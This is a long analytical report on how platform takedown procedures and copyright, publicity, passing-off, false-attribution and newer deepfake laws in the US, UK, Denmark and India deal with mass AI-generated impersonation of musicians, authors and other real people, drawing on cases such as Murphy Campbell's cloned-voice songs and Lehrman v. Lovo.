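# Whether platform takedown systems can handle mass AI-generated impersonation of real people

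## How takedown works and what AI impersonation changes

AI impersonation is AI-generated material that someone presents as the work, voice, face or words of a real person who did not make or approve it. Anyone who wants it removed usually has to use a takedown system, in which a platform receives complaints about particular items and decides whether to remove each one. Legislators designed the model for these systems around 2000 to deal with unauthorised copies of songs, films and pictures. Generative AI has since made convincing fakes cheap to produce in bulk. Chow (2026), in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming*, reports that by March 2026 Sony Music had requested the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs impersonating its artists. The streaming service Deezer was receiving 50,000 AI-generated tracks a day, though that count includes tracks that impersonate nobody. It is far from clear that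 a the procedure can keep up with production on that scale when someone has to find and report each item.

### One fake song, from upload to re-upload

In January 2026 Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found several songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never released there. The vocals sounded wrong, and she concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and uploaded the covers under her name. O’Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, ran one of the tracks, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated.

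Putting a song on someone else's artist page takes little skill. Musicians generally reach streaming services through a distributor, such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which delivers a recording to many services with an artist's name attached. Many distributors do little to check that the name belongs to the customer. In September 2026, Maiberg generated a song from a simple prompt and released it on the official Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music pages of the Brooklyn punk band Lathe of Heaven, without the band's knowledge (*I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, 2026).

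Nobody notifies the real artist when this happens. Campbell noticed the fakes herself, while other musicians have heard about them from listeners. MusicRadar's *I'll never be able to sing that perfectly in tune* reports that the English folk singer Emily Portman learned of a fake album called *Orca* when a fan wrote to praise it. A member of the band Here We Go Magic told Michigan Public (2025) that he woke up to Instagram messages about a new single that did not sound like the band. Finding fakes this way depends on an attentive audience and works worst for performers who are inactive or dead, whose pages scammers also target.

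Once she has found the item, the artist needs a ground for complaint. Copyright works for some AI fakes. Chow reports that someone ran a snippet of the British singer Benedict Cork's unfinished song through a music generator and released the completed version under another name. The result still contained Cork's song, and he got it removed after a few days. Copyright is less useful against a cloned voice. Jonathan Coote, an intellectual property lawyer, told Fortune (2023) that in the US and most other countries nobody can copyright a voice or a general musical sound. Copyright was even harder for Campbell to use because she sings traditional ballads in the public domain. She could own copyright in her recordings of them, but the fakes were new recordings.

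Rights holders have sometimes used copyright against cloned voices anyway. According to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025), Universal Music Group invoked it in 2023 against a song that imitated Drake and The Weeknd, and Spotify and other platforms took the song down. The other main option is a claim over the voice or likeness itself, and its strength depends heavily on where the person lives. Spotify's help page, *Music that impersonates another artist's voice*, directs artists to a legal form where they choose "Publicity / Likeness" as the type of report.

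The complainant must then prove their identity. Spotify acts on a cloned voice only after a claim from the artist or someone acting on the artist's behalf, because it says it cannot know whether the artist agreed to the use. The rule is sensible, but it prevents a fan who spots a fake from filing the complaint. The uploader may face no comparable test. Paul Bender, whose band The Sweet Enoughs was credited with four AI songs it had not made, described how uploaders confirm their identity in an AFP story published by Communicate Online as *‘Easiest scam in the world’*: "You just say: ‘Yes that's me’".

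The victim then files a notice, a complaint that identifies the item and gives the ground for removing it. One upload through a distributor can reach every major service, but each service takes its own notices, so the victim has to file the same complaint with each one unless the distributor withdraws the release everywhere. Campbell's fakes had reached Spotify, YouTube Music and Apple Music. Getting them down took some time, and she told O'Brien that she "became a pest".

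Spotify says it reviews every submission and exempts certain forms of parody. The reviewer therefore has to judge whether the voice is recognisably the complainant's and whether the track is permitted parody, and the audio alone may not settle either question. If the reviewer agrees with the complaint, the platform removes the item. For Portman and Bender, removal took from 24 hours to eight weeks, depending on the service, Communicate Online reports.

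An uploader can try to reverse a removal by sending a counter-notice, a formal reply that the removal was mistaken. Someone faking a folk singer for royalties has little reason to send one, because US copyright law requires it to include a name, an address and a statement under penalty of perjury, and uploading again is easier. By April 2026 Campbell's fakes seemed to be gone from YouTube Music and Apple Music, but O'Brien could still find at least one on Spotify, under a second artist profile also named Murphy Campbell.

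### The copyright procedure behind the steps

Most takedown systems are modelled on section 512 of Title 17 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The section offers online services a safe harbour, which protects them from having to pay money for their users' copyright infringements as long as they meet set conditions.

The statute, published on GovInfo, sets conditions for platforms that host users' material. A platform that knows of infringement, or of facts that make it apparent, must act "expeditiously" to remove the material. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It must also name an agent to receive notices, respond expeditiously to them, and have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section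 512 of Title 17* explains that compliance is voluntary, but a platform that ignores a notice gives up its protection and risks being held liable in court.

A valid notice has six elements:

- the signature of the copyright owner or an authorised agent;
- the work that the complainant believes someone has infringed;
- the infringing material, with enough information for the platform to locate it, which often means a specific web address;
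- contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The statute does not define "expeditious" removal in hours or days. The US Copyright Office advises that the time depends on the type and size of the service, and that larger services should generally move faster. After removing the material, the platform must promptly tell the uploader, who may send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must identify the removed material and its former location, state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or misidentification, and accept the jurisdiction of a US federal court. The platform forwards the counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material 10 to 14 business days after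 receiving it, unless the complainant reports having filed a lawsuit. For a US work, the complainant must register the copyright before suing, though not before sending the original notice. A contested removal can therefore quickly become expensive for an individual artist.

Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the resulting damages. A platform that removes material in good faith is safe from claims by the uploader if it follows the counter-notice steps. These rules make removal the low-risk response to a copyright notice that looks valid. The safe harbour covers only copyright infringement, so platforms don't have the same incentive to act on a complaint about a voice or a face. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, a person who appears in a photograph but did not take it most likely cannot use section 512 to have it removed,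 and has to rely on privacy law, publicity law or the website's own terms.

The procedure spread well beyond the United States. The European Union adopted a similar system in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and Google processes copyright complaints from every country in the DMCA's format, according to Erickson and Kretschmer, two copyright scholars who reviewed the research on notice and takedown in 2021. They describe it as a way of sharing the costs of detection and enforcement between rights holders and platforms. In practice, rights holders search for infringing material and send notices for platforms to process. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) gathered surveys and interviews from more than three dozen respondents and found that many services still received few notices and handled them by hand, while some of the largest had automated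 the work so heavily that little room remained for human judgement.

Rights holders' oldest complaint is that removed material comes back. Section 512 covers the item identified in a notice, so a new upload of the same song requires a new notice. Many rights holders have therefore asked for staydown, a duty or practice of keeping removed material from reappearing. According to a summary by Authors Alliance (2020), a group that represents authors, the Copyright Office concluded in 2020 that the balance of section 512 had shifted against copyright owners, but it recommended clarifying the law rather than rebuilding it. Users' groups had told the Office that mistaken notices were taking down legitimate material. The European Union moved further towards prevention with a 2019 copyright directive. Newer statutes in several places set removal duties for intimate images and for digital replicas,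 which are realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance.

### Forms of impersonation

Songs are the best-documented case in music, and they also show where the definition of impersonation ends. The Velvet Sundown, an AI-made band with a large following on Spotify, does not pretend to be an existing artist, so GBH judged that its page broke no rules. With books and articles, the impersonator usually takes only a name, generating a text and selling or publishing it as the work of a real author.

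Many talking-head videos that show real people saying things they never said are scam adverts. Fortune (2024) reports that a US legislative proposal on unauthorised deepfakes cited two examples from 2023, the Drake and Weeknd song and a dental-plan advert with a fake Tom Hanks. The targets now include people with much smaller followings. MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026) quotes a *Rolling Stone* article about podcasters and TikTok creators who found replicas of themselves promoting companies they had never heard of. The same article cites a database of AI incidents in which records of malicious actors using AI for disinformation and scams rose from 20 in 2022 to 211 in 2025. The database collects media reports, so the rise partly reflects press attention. Some of the fraud also moves out of public view early. AARP's *Think Blake Shelton or Kevin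 Costner Is Really Messaging You?* warns of fake celebrities who answer a fan's post and then ask to continue in a private messaging app, where the real celebrity cannot see the conversation.

Fake sexual images place a real person's face or body in a scene that never happened. They cause harm even when everyone knows they are fake. An "AI-generated" label might keep a listener from mistaking a fake folk album for a real one, but it does little for a person whose classmates are sharing a fake nude.

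### A copy and a new likeness

A pirated recording has an original that a computer can compare it with. File-matching systems do this by computing a short code, called a fingerprint or hash, from each file's content. Identical or near-identical files produce the same or nearly the same code. Once the rights holder supplies the original, the platform can check every upload against it without waiting for a complaint.

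A newly generated song in Campbell's voice has no original to match. Each request to the software produces a new recording, so two fakes of the same singer can differ as much, as files, as any two songs. In Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026), Roy LaManna, the founder of the distributor Vydia, says that claims in YouTube's matching system need an exact match and that an AI reworking of a song will not trigger a claim.

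LaManna was defending his company, Vydia, at the time over a second incident involving Campbell. In March 2026 a Vydia customer had uploaded videos and used them to claim several of Campbell's genuine YouTube performances through the matching system. Campbell then received a notice that she was sharing revenue with the supposed owners. Vydia later released the claims and banned the customer. LaManna said the incident was unrelated to the AI covers, and guessed that the customer had exploited the fact that Campbell's recordings were not in the fingerprint databases and registered first. If he is right, file matching missed the imitations of Campbell's voice and then allowed someone else to claim her real recordings.

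File matching still has some use against impersonation because scammers sometimes reuse songs. The folk singer Ormella told Chow that the AI song on her Spotify page also appeared on another singer's pages with a different title and cover. If the audio was the same, a fingerprint of the first upload, taken when it was removed, could have caught the second. But scammers can avoid a match by generating a new song for each victim, which costs very little.

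Likeness detection instead compares uploads with a stored template of a person's face or voice. It can in principle find a video or song that nobody has seen or heard before. It cannot determine whether the person consented, so somebody still has to decide that for each item it finds.

### Four measures of coping

Four measures separate the ways in which a takedown system can succeed or fail.

- **Share found** is the proportion of all impersonating items on a platform that anyone identifies, whether the victim, a stranger or the platform itself. Complaint records supply only the top half of this fraction. The bottom half is unknown unless researchers plant the items themselves or search a platform independently.
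- **Takedown delay** is the time from an item's publication to its removal. Platforms tend to count from the notice, which leaves out the period when nobody had noticed. In Portman's case Spotify said that it removed the fake albums once someone flagged them, while Portman said that it took three weeks to put her page right, as MusicRadar reports; neither account covers the time before the fan's message. An average over removed items also leaves out those that are still up, and so makes the system look faster than it is.
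- **Accuracy** is how often the decision is right, and it can go wrong in both directions. A platform may keep an impersonation, or it may remove lawful or permitted material because of a mistaken or abusive notice, which is over-removal. Small error rates can hide many people: Vydia told O’Brien that 0.02 percent of its more than six million YouTube claims had proved invalid, which comes to at least 1,200 claims, and that leaves out any bad claim that nobody challenged.
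- **Recurrence** is whether the impersonation comes back after removal. The same file may return, or the same uploader may publish a new fake of the same person. Digital Watch's *Musicians report surge in AI fakes appearing on Spotify and iTunes* notes that many of the fake folk albums of 2025 seemed to come from one source, with similar artwork and similar label names, so a count of removed albums would say little about whether anyone had stopped the person making them.

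## What an impersonated person can claim in law

Most of the claims open to an impersonated person long predate generative AI. Some fit a cloned voice or a fake book well, but others don't apply because of a detail that made sense when the imitator was human. The differences matter even to people who will never sue, because complainants have to give a legal ground on a takedown form.

### Copyright and the borrowed voice

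Copyright usually gives a singer no claim against a new song that imitates her voice. It protects recordings, melodies and lyrics, and a song with a new melody and new lyrics may copy none of them.

Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act limits the main rights in a recording to the actual sounds fixed in it, and explicitly allows anyone to make an independent recording that imitates them. Congress passed the rule in the 1970s, when imitating a singer meant hiring another singer.

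Oetken (2025), a federal judge in New York, applied the rule to AI in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*. The plaintiffs, voice-over actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance marketplace Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. The buyers told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research, and Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. According to the actors, the buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company that cloned both voices and sold them to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard Lehrman's voice narrating a podcast he had never recorded.

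Lovo asked the court to dismiss the whole case. A judge deciding such a request assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the July 2025 ruling settled which claims could proceed and made no finding about what Lovo had done. Judge Oetken dismissed the copyright claims over the clones' output because the clones imitated qualities such as pitch, timbre and cadence, and the actors did not allege that the software had reproduced their recordings. A voice itself is too abstract for copyright. He let Sage proceed with her claim that Lovo had used part of her real recording in presentations to investors.

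The actors also argued that Lovo had infringed their copyright by training its model on the recordings. Oetken dismissed that claim because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training involved, but he allowed them to amend it. Even a successful training claim would be of limited use to most impersonation victims, because it would be against the company that built the software, not the stranger who uploaded the song.

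Copyright does help when the fake copies existing material. A track that samples a real recording infringes its copyright, and a track that reuses a melody or lyrics may also infringe, as with Benedict Cork's unfinished song. A face swap built on a real photograph copies the photograph, but the claim normally belongs to the photographer, not the person pictured. UK performers have a separate right in recordings of their performances, but *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026), an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that this right may not cover a wholly new performance in a cloned voice.

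### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is the legal claim closest to an impersonated person's complaint. It lets people control commercial use of their name, voice or likeness, and exists mainly in US state law.

The best-known voice case began when Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car advert. She declined. The agency, which had a licence for the song, then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Midler had to rely on judge-made law because California's publicity statute covered only the use of a person's actual voice.

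The same court applied the rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Tom Waits refused on principle to appear in adverts, and Frito-Lay ran a radio advert for Doritos with a singer who imitated his gravelly voice. A jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages on the voice claim, and the appeals court upheld both. *White v. Samsung*, decided the same year, involved a much looser imitation. Samsung advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig and evening gown beside a game-show board, and the court let Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, take her claim to a jury. She had to show that Samsung used her identity to its own advantage without her consent and that this injured her, but she did not have to show that it used her name, face or voice.

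These cases suit AI imitation in one respect, because the court cared about whose identity the advertiser took, not how the imitator produced the sound. They fit Murphy Campbell's situation less well, because Midler and Waits were famous and the defendants were selling cars and corn chips. Campbell's voice is known mainly to people who follow folk music, and a fake Campbell song is itself the product rather than an advertisement for one.

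New York's statute does not require the person suing to be famous. As Oetken explains, a person suing under sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law must show that the defendant used their name, portrait, picture or voice within New York, for advertising or trade, and without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not protect living people from digital replicas, because the provision on replicas that the legislature added in 2021 covered only the dead. Oetken rejected the argument. The state's highest court had already accepted in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a person's "portrait", so the legislature did not need to add living people, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He also found that giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo from the claim.

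The voice claim therefore went ahead, though the actors still had to prove it. Their evidence that the clones were recognisable came partly from colleagues in the industry and partly from Lovo's marketing, which described its voices as almost indistinguishable from real ones. Someone impersonated by an anonymous uploader has no such marketing to use as evidence.

Tennessee went further with its ELVIS (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) Act. Fenwick's *Navigating AI Liability Under the Revised NO FAKES Act* (2026), also from a law firm, reports that the ELVIS Act has been in force since July 2024 and protects any individual, not only musicians. Its definition of "voice" includes a simulation, which California's statute did not cover in Midler's case. The Act also applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise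 it, or who distributes tools whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorised replicas. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf, so a label's legal department can act for many artists at once.

Publicity rights are still hard to use against a large number of fakes. They vary from state to state, and the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a nationwide right, had cleared only a Senate committee by late June 2026. New York allows only one year to sue, counted from first publication rather than discovery, so the claim can expire before the person finds the fake. Oetken thought that Lovo might have restarted the one-year period each time its software produced new clips, but that reasoning does not obviously help against a single song that has been on a streaming service for two years. New York's statute also does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public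 interest.

### False endorsement and the limit on authorship claims

Waits also won a claim under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute. The section prohibits using a name, symbol or other device in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. In the courts that cover New York, the plaintiff must prove that they have a distinctive mark and that confusion is likely. Courts have treated a person's image, persona or voice as something like a mark. The plaintiff does not have to be a celebrity, but enough people must recognise them for confusion to be possible.

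The claim failed in Lovo's case. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work as a mark, but Lehrman and Sage sell their voices as a service. Customers buy the narration itself, and the voice does not identify the business the recording came from. He compared the case with an earlier one over a baseball calendar with photographs of Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognisable, but his daughters lost because the photographs showed what was in the calendar, not who had produced or approved it.

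Oetken also worried that if a voice were a mark in itself, an established actor could sue a newcomer who happened to sound similar, because the Lanham Act does not require intent. A person can also sign such rights away. Oetken mentions that the explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society, which later successfully sued his granddaughter for using his name and likeness in her own business.

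His reasoning is less of an obstacle when the fake carries the victim's name. On a streaming service, the artist's name at the top of a page identifies whose music it is, as a trademark does. Campbell should therefore have a stronger false-endorsement claim over a fake song uploaded to Campbell's own page than over the same song released under an invented name. Some celebrities have tried to strengthen their position by registering trademarks. Fenwick reports that Matthew McConaughey secured registrations for elements of his voice and likeness and that Taylor Swift has made similar filings, but the firm doubts that trademark law gives enough protection against AI replicas.

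The Supreme Court's decision in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) makes section 43(a) harder to use for books. A company had copied a television series whose copyright had expired, edited it and sold it as its own. Fox argued that this misled buyers about the origin of the videos. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means whoever produced the physical goods for sale, not the author of the ideas or words in them. It feared that a broader reading would give authors a kind of perpetual copyright through trademark law.

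Dastar had put its own name on someone else's work, and an AI impersonator does the reverse. The victim can therefore still argue that section 43(a) applies, because it also covers confusion about "sponsorship" and "approval", and readers who see a novelist's name on a cover will assume that she approved the book. *King v. Innovation Books* (1992) supports this argument. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld an order against marketing a film as "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", because King had no part in making it. But the decision came before *Dastar*, and it is unsettled how far section 43(a) still covers false claims of authorship. The section's separate ban on false advertising is an even weaker basis for a lawsuit, since Oetken notes that courts following *Dastar* have held that it excludes such claims.

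### Passing off in the United Kingdom

Britain has no general right of publicity. According to CMS's summary, the government's March 2026 *Report on Copyright and AI* describes a patchwork of protections that includes data protection, defamation and passing off. Passing off is the common-law claim against misrepresenting goods or services as coming from, or endorsed by, someone else. The claimant must prove goodwill (the reputation that attracts customers to a business), a misrepresentation and damage.

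English judges long doubted that a celebrity could use passing off against a false endorsement, since the celebrity and the advertiser were usually in different trades. *Irvine v. Talksport* (2002) removed that doubt. A radio station had altered a photograph of the racing driver Eddie Irvine so that he seemed to be holding a radio instead of a mobile phone, and put it in a brochure for potential advertisers. The judge held that Irvine had to show that he had a significant reputation at the time, and that a not insignificant part of his market would believe the false message of endorsement. An AI-generated image would serve as well as an altered photograph in such a claim today. Irvine succeeded, and the Court of Appeal later set his damages at £25,000, the fee he would have charged.

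*Fenty v. Arcadia* shows that a celebrity's claim can depend on what buyers believe. The clothing chain Topshop sold a T-shirt with a photograph of Rihanna, whose surname is Fenty, under a licence from the photographer but not from her. She won in 2013, and again on appeal in 2015, because many buyers were likely to think that she had authorised the shirt. Topshop had previously publicised its links with her, and the picture resembled the artwork for one of her albums. The Court of Appeal stressed that English law gives celebrities no general right to control their image, and one of the judges thought the case was close to the borderline.

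A private person usually fails at the first element, goodwill. If a scammer uses a teacher's cloned voice to advertise an investment scheme, the teacher suffers harm, but she has no goodwill for the scammer to damage because nobody was buying anything because of her voice. CMS similarly says that lesser-known performers rarely benefit from passing off. A working folk singer with paying listeners has some goodwill, perhaps only among a small audience, and would have to spend money to prove it.

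### False attribution of authorship

UK law offers a much simpler claim to someone named as the author of a work they did not write. Section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives a person the right not to have a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work falsely attributed to them as author. The right covers both express and implied attributions and lasts until 20 years after the person's death.

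The leading case, *Clark v. Associated Newspapers* (1998), concerned a parody. In 1997 the London *Evening Standard* published a column called "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", with a photograph of Clark, a Conservative politician famous for his published diaries. A journalist, Peter Bradshaw, had imagined what Clark might write. The introduction to each column named Bradshaw as the writer, but the judge found that the title and photograph made a stronger impression than the small print. Clark won on both false attribution and passing off.

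To succeed in passing off, Clark had to show that a substantial number of readers were deceived and that this threatened his goodwill as a writer. The judge decided the false attribution claim by asking what the column would convey to a reasonable reader. Clark did not need goodwill or proof of damage for that claim, so it is also open to people who have never sold any writing. The case also suggests that a small "AI-generated" label would not be enough to avoid liability if a book's cover named a real author in large type.

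Section 84 fits AI text unusually well. Britain's 1988 copyright Act recognises computer-generated works that have no human author. It excludes them from an author's right to be named and right to object to derogatory treatment, but not from section 84's protection against false attribution. The section fits music less well because it covers naming someone as the composer of a song but not naming them only as the performer, and listeners usually take the name on an artist page to be the performer's.

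The federal Copyright Act gives artists a right to keep their names off works they did not create, but only for a narrow class of visual art such as paintings, sculptures and limited-edition prints. US law has no equivalent right for books.

### Denmark, the UK and India

After a political agreement in June 2025, the Danish government drafted an amendment to the Copyright Act that would bar anyone from sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. A second protection would cover realistic imitations of artists' performances (*Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes*, European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). The protection for appearance and voice would last 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the draft sent to the European Commission covered foreigners as well as Danes. A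 victim would not need to be famous, to have lost money or to show that anyone believed the fake.

The start date of Denmark's deepfake bill has slipped repeatedly. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* gave it as 31 March 2026, and a later version of the draft gave 1 July. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill only on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year.

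The draft relies on notices. It would make an unauthorised imitation illegal content that people could report to platforms under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online services. The Danish culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, noted in its outline of the 2025 agreement that regulators can fine a platform that fails to respond to a notice. It also acknowledged that the rules apply only in Denmark, so an item removed there can stay visible in other countries. The victim still has to find each imitation. According to B.T., Stampe cited Karsten Hønge, a Danish politician whom fakers had misused in hundreds of posts about Greenland.

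The exemption for satire is the hardest part of the draft to apply. It covers imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Stampe said the courts would have to draw the line and admitted that doing so would be difficult. Platform moderators will have to make the same judgment before the courts do, and much faster.

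Critics have also questioned the use of copyright law. In October 2025, a question to the minister in the Danish parliament cited the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz's objection that Denmark had chosen the wrong legal framework (Folketinget, 2025). The question contrasted copyright's usual purpose, which is to let owners license and sell, with the aim of stopping people from sharing imitations. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) warns that treating a voice as intellectual property may make it transferable. A young singer could then sign away control of her own voice in a recording contract, much as Cousteau signed away his name.

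The UK is at an earlier stage. The March 2026 report proposed exploring options for dealing with unauthorised digital replicas, including a new personality right, and studying other countries' approaches. Until Parliament acts, British victims have to rely on a mix of existing legal claims.

Indian courts have moved faster than legislators. With no dedicated statute, they derive personality rights from privacy, passing off and performers' rights. The Delhi High Court set out the basic test in a 2012 case about a jewellery advert. The claimant must have an enforceable right in their identity, and the public must be able to identify them from the defendant's use. In 2023 the same court gave the actor Anil Kapoor an interim order protecting his name, image and voice, including AI versions, against both named defendants and unidentified people. In 2024 the Bombay High Court ordered companies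 to stop offering AI tools that imitated the voice of the singer Arijit Singh.

Some of these orders cover material that does not exist yet. In May 2025 the Delhi High Court granted the spiritual teacher Sadhguru a "dynamic+" injunction, a form it had developed for film piracy. Someone with a dynamic order can add new sites or accounts to it as they appear, without starting a new lawsuit each time. Of the remedies here, this one deals most directly with fakes that come back after removal. But courts have granted many of the orders at an early stage, after hearing little or nothing from the people who posted the material, and a broad order can also cover jokes and criticism. The claimants so far have mostly been celebrities who can afford to litigate in a high court.

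### One fake book, claim by claim

Suppose someone uses AI to generate a crime novel and sells the paperback and e-book online as a living novelist's latest work. Her name and photograph are on the cover, but the text copies none of her sentences or characters.

A novelist's copyright in her books gives her no claim against someone who imitates her style or uses her name, since copyright protects neither. If the seller's cover uses a photograph she took, she can send a copyright notice and get that cover removed, but the seller can replace the picture and keep selling the book.

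In New York, her right-of-publicity claim looks good. The seller used her name and picture for trade without written consent, and if customers in the state could buy the book, the use took place there. The seller might say that the name belongs to someone else or is a pen name, which would be plausible if the name were common and no photograph appeared with it. A false-endorsement claim is also arguable, particularly if readers have bought the fake by mistake, but the seller will probably cite *Dastar* and argue that her real complaint is about authorship.

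If the book is on sale in Britain, her best claim is under section 84. The novel is a literary work, the cover attributes it to her, and she did not write it. She does not have to prove lost sales. The Act also covers a business that deals in copies when it knows, or has reason to believe, that the attribution is false. A clear complaint with evidence gives a bookshop reason to believe this, so she can use section 84 to put pressure on a retailer as well as the seller. She can also claim passing off, because a published novelist has goodwill that angry reviews of the fake could damage. A first-time author whose own book has not yet come out could probably claim only under section 84.

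Denmark's bill would do little for her because it covers realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or artistic performance, and the seller has used her name and a real photograph. If the seller had generated a realistic portrait of her for the cover, the bill could apply to that picture. An Indian court could protect her name if she were well known there, and a dynamic order could also cover the next fake.

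Her biggest problem may be finding a defendant. The seller may be anonymous and in another country, and identifying, serving and suing them could cost far more than the book earned. If ten sellers do the same thing, she has ten defendants to trace. In practice she would use most of these claims as grounds for a complaint to the shop, whose own liability depends on separate rules for platforms.

| Claim | Who can sue | What they must prove | Against whom | Use at volume |
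|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Owner of the copied recording, song, text or photograph | Ownership and copying of protected material | The uploader; sometimes the platform | Good through notices, but only if the fake contains copied material |
| Right of publicity (US states) | The person; in Tennessee, also a record company with an exclusive contract | In New York: use of name, likeness or voice in the state, for advertising or trade, without written consent | The commercial user; in Tennessee, also knowing distributors and makers of replica tools | Poor in court; useful as a ground for complaints |
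| False endorsement (US) | Someone whose name or persona works as a mark | A distinctive mark and likely confusion | The seller or advertiser | Poor; depends on evidence about recognition and confusion |
| Passing off (UK) | Someone with goodwill | Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage | The seller or advertiser | Poor; costly to prove and closed to most private people |
| False attribution (UK) | Anyone falsely named as author, and their estate for 20 years | A work and a false attribution to them; for some defendants, also knowledge | The publisher, and businesses that knowingly deal in copies | Fair for books and articles, since the proof is simple; weak for performers |
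| Danish likeness right (bill) | Anyone whose appearance or voice someone realistically imitates; performers | Sharing without consent, outside the satire exception | Whoever shares it, with notices to platforms | Potentially good, but item by item and only in Denmark |
| Personality rights (India) | In practice, mostly celebrities | An enforceable right in their identity, and that the public can identify them | Named and unidentified users, with orders to platforms | Good once a dynamic order exists; expensive to obtain |

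## Which laws make platforms remove material, and how fast

A victim with a good claim against the uploader may have none against the platform. A convenience store's security camera photographed Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, without her knowledge, and someone used the photograph in a Facebook advert for a dating app. Pennsylvania law gave her a right over commercial use of her likeness, but a court first had to decide whether her claim against Facebook was barred by a federal statute that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what other people post.

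### Section 230 and the split over likeness

Congress added Section 230 to the Communications Act in 1996. Under it, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Unlike the copyright safe harbour, this protection doesn't depend on the service responding to notices.

In 1995 someone posted adverts on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. Zeran complained and AOL removed the advert, but new ones appeared and he kept receiving abusive calls. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected AOL from liability even for adverts it knew about. The judges feared that if complaints could make services liable, they would remove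 whatever anyone complained about.

Section 230 has an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it includes state publicity rights. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), an adult magazine publisher that had acquired publicity rights from its models sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites with stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. It reasoned that because state laws differ so much, exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of section 230.

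The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). Two of the three judges held that state laws too can count as intellectual property law and that Hepp's claim was an intellectual property claim, so section 230 did not protect Facebook from it. They did not decide whether Facebook had violated her rights. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, and neither court covers North Carolina, where Murphy Campbell lives.

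A false endorsement claim avoids this problem because it falls under federal trademark law, which gives the victim a good argument that the exception covers it. But a host is usually liable for a user's trademark violation only if it knew about the particular item and continued to help the user. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), eBay was not liable merely because it knew in general that sellers were offering counterfeit jewellery. So even a victim with a claim against the host has to find each fake and report it.

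### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, step by step

Congress created a separate removal duty for sexual images in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. Section 2 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Section 3 sets out what platforms must do when a victim complains, and they had a year to prepare.

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' material. It also applies to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images, even if users don't supply them. Email and internet access providers are exempt, as are services that mainly offer material they selected themselves, with user comments as an extra. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency that enforces section 3, says the duty covers messaging apps.

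The person in the image, or someone they have authorised, starts the process by sending a signed written request. The request must identify the image well enough for the platform to find it, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to publication. It should also include any information that would help the platform determine that there was no consent. The sender doesn't have to swear to any of this under penalty of perjury or own the copyright, which often belongs to whoever took the photograph.

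After receiving a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image. Within the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The Act does not define "identical", so a platform could argue that the duty does not cover a cropped version. The Act also does not clearly require the platform to block a copy that someone uploads a month later. A different image of the same person requires a new request.

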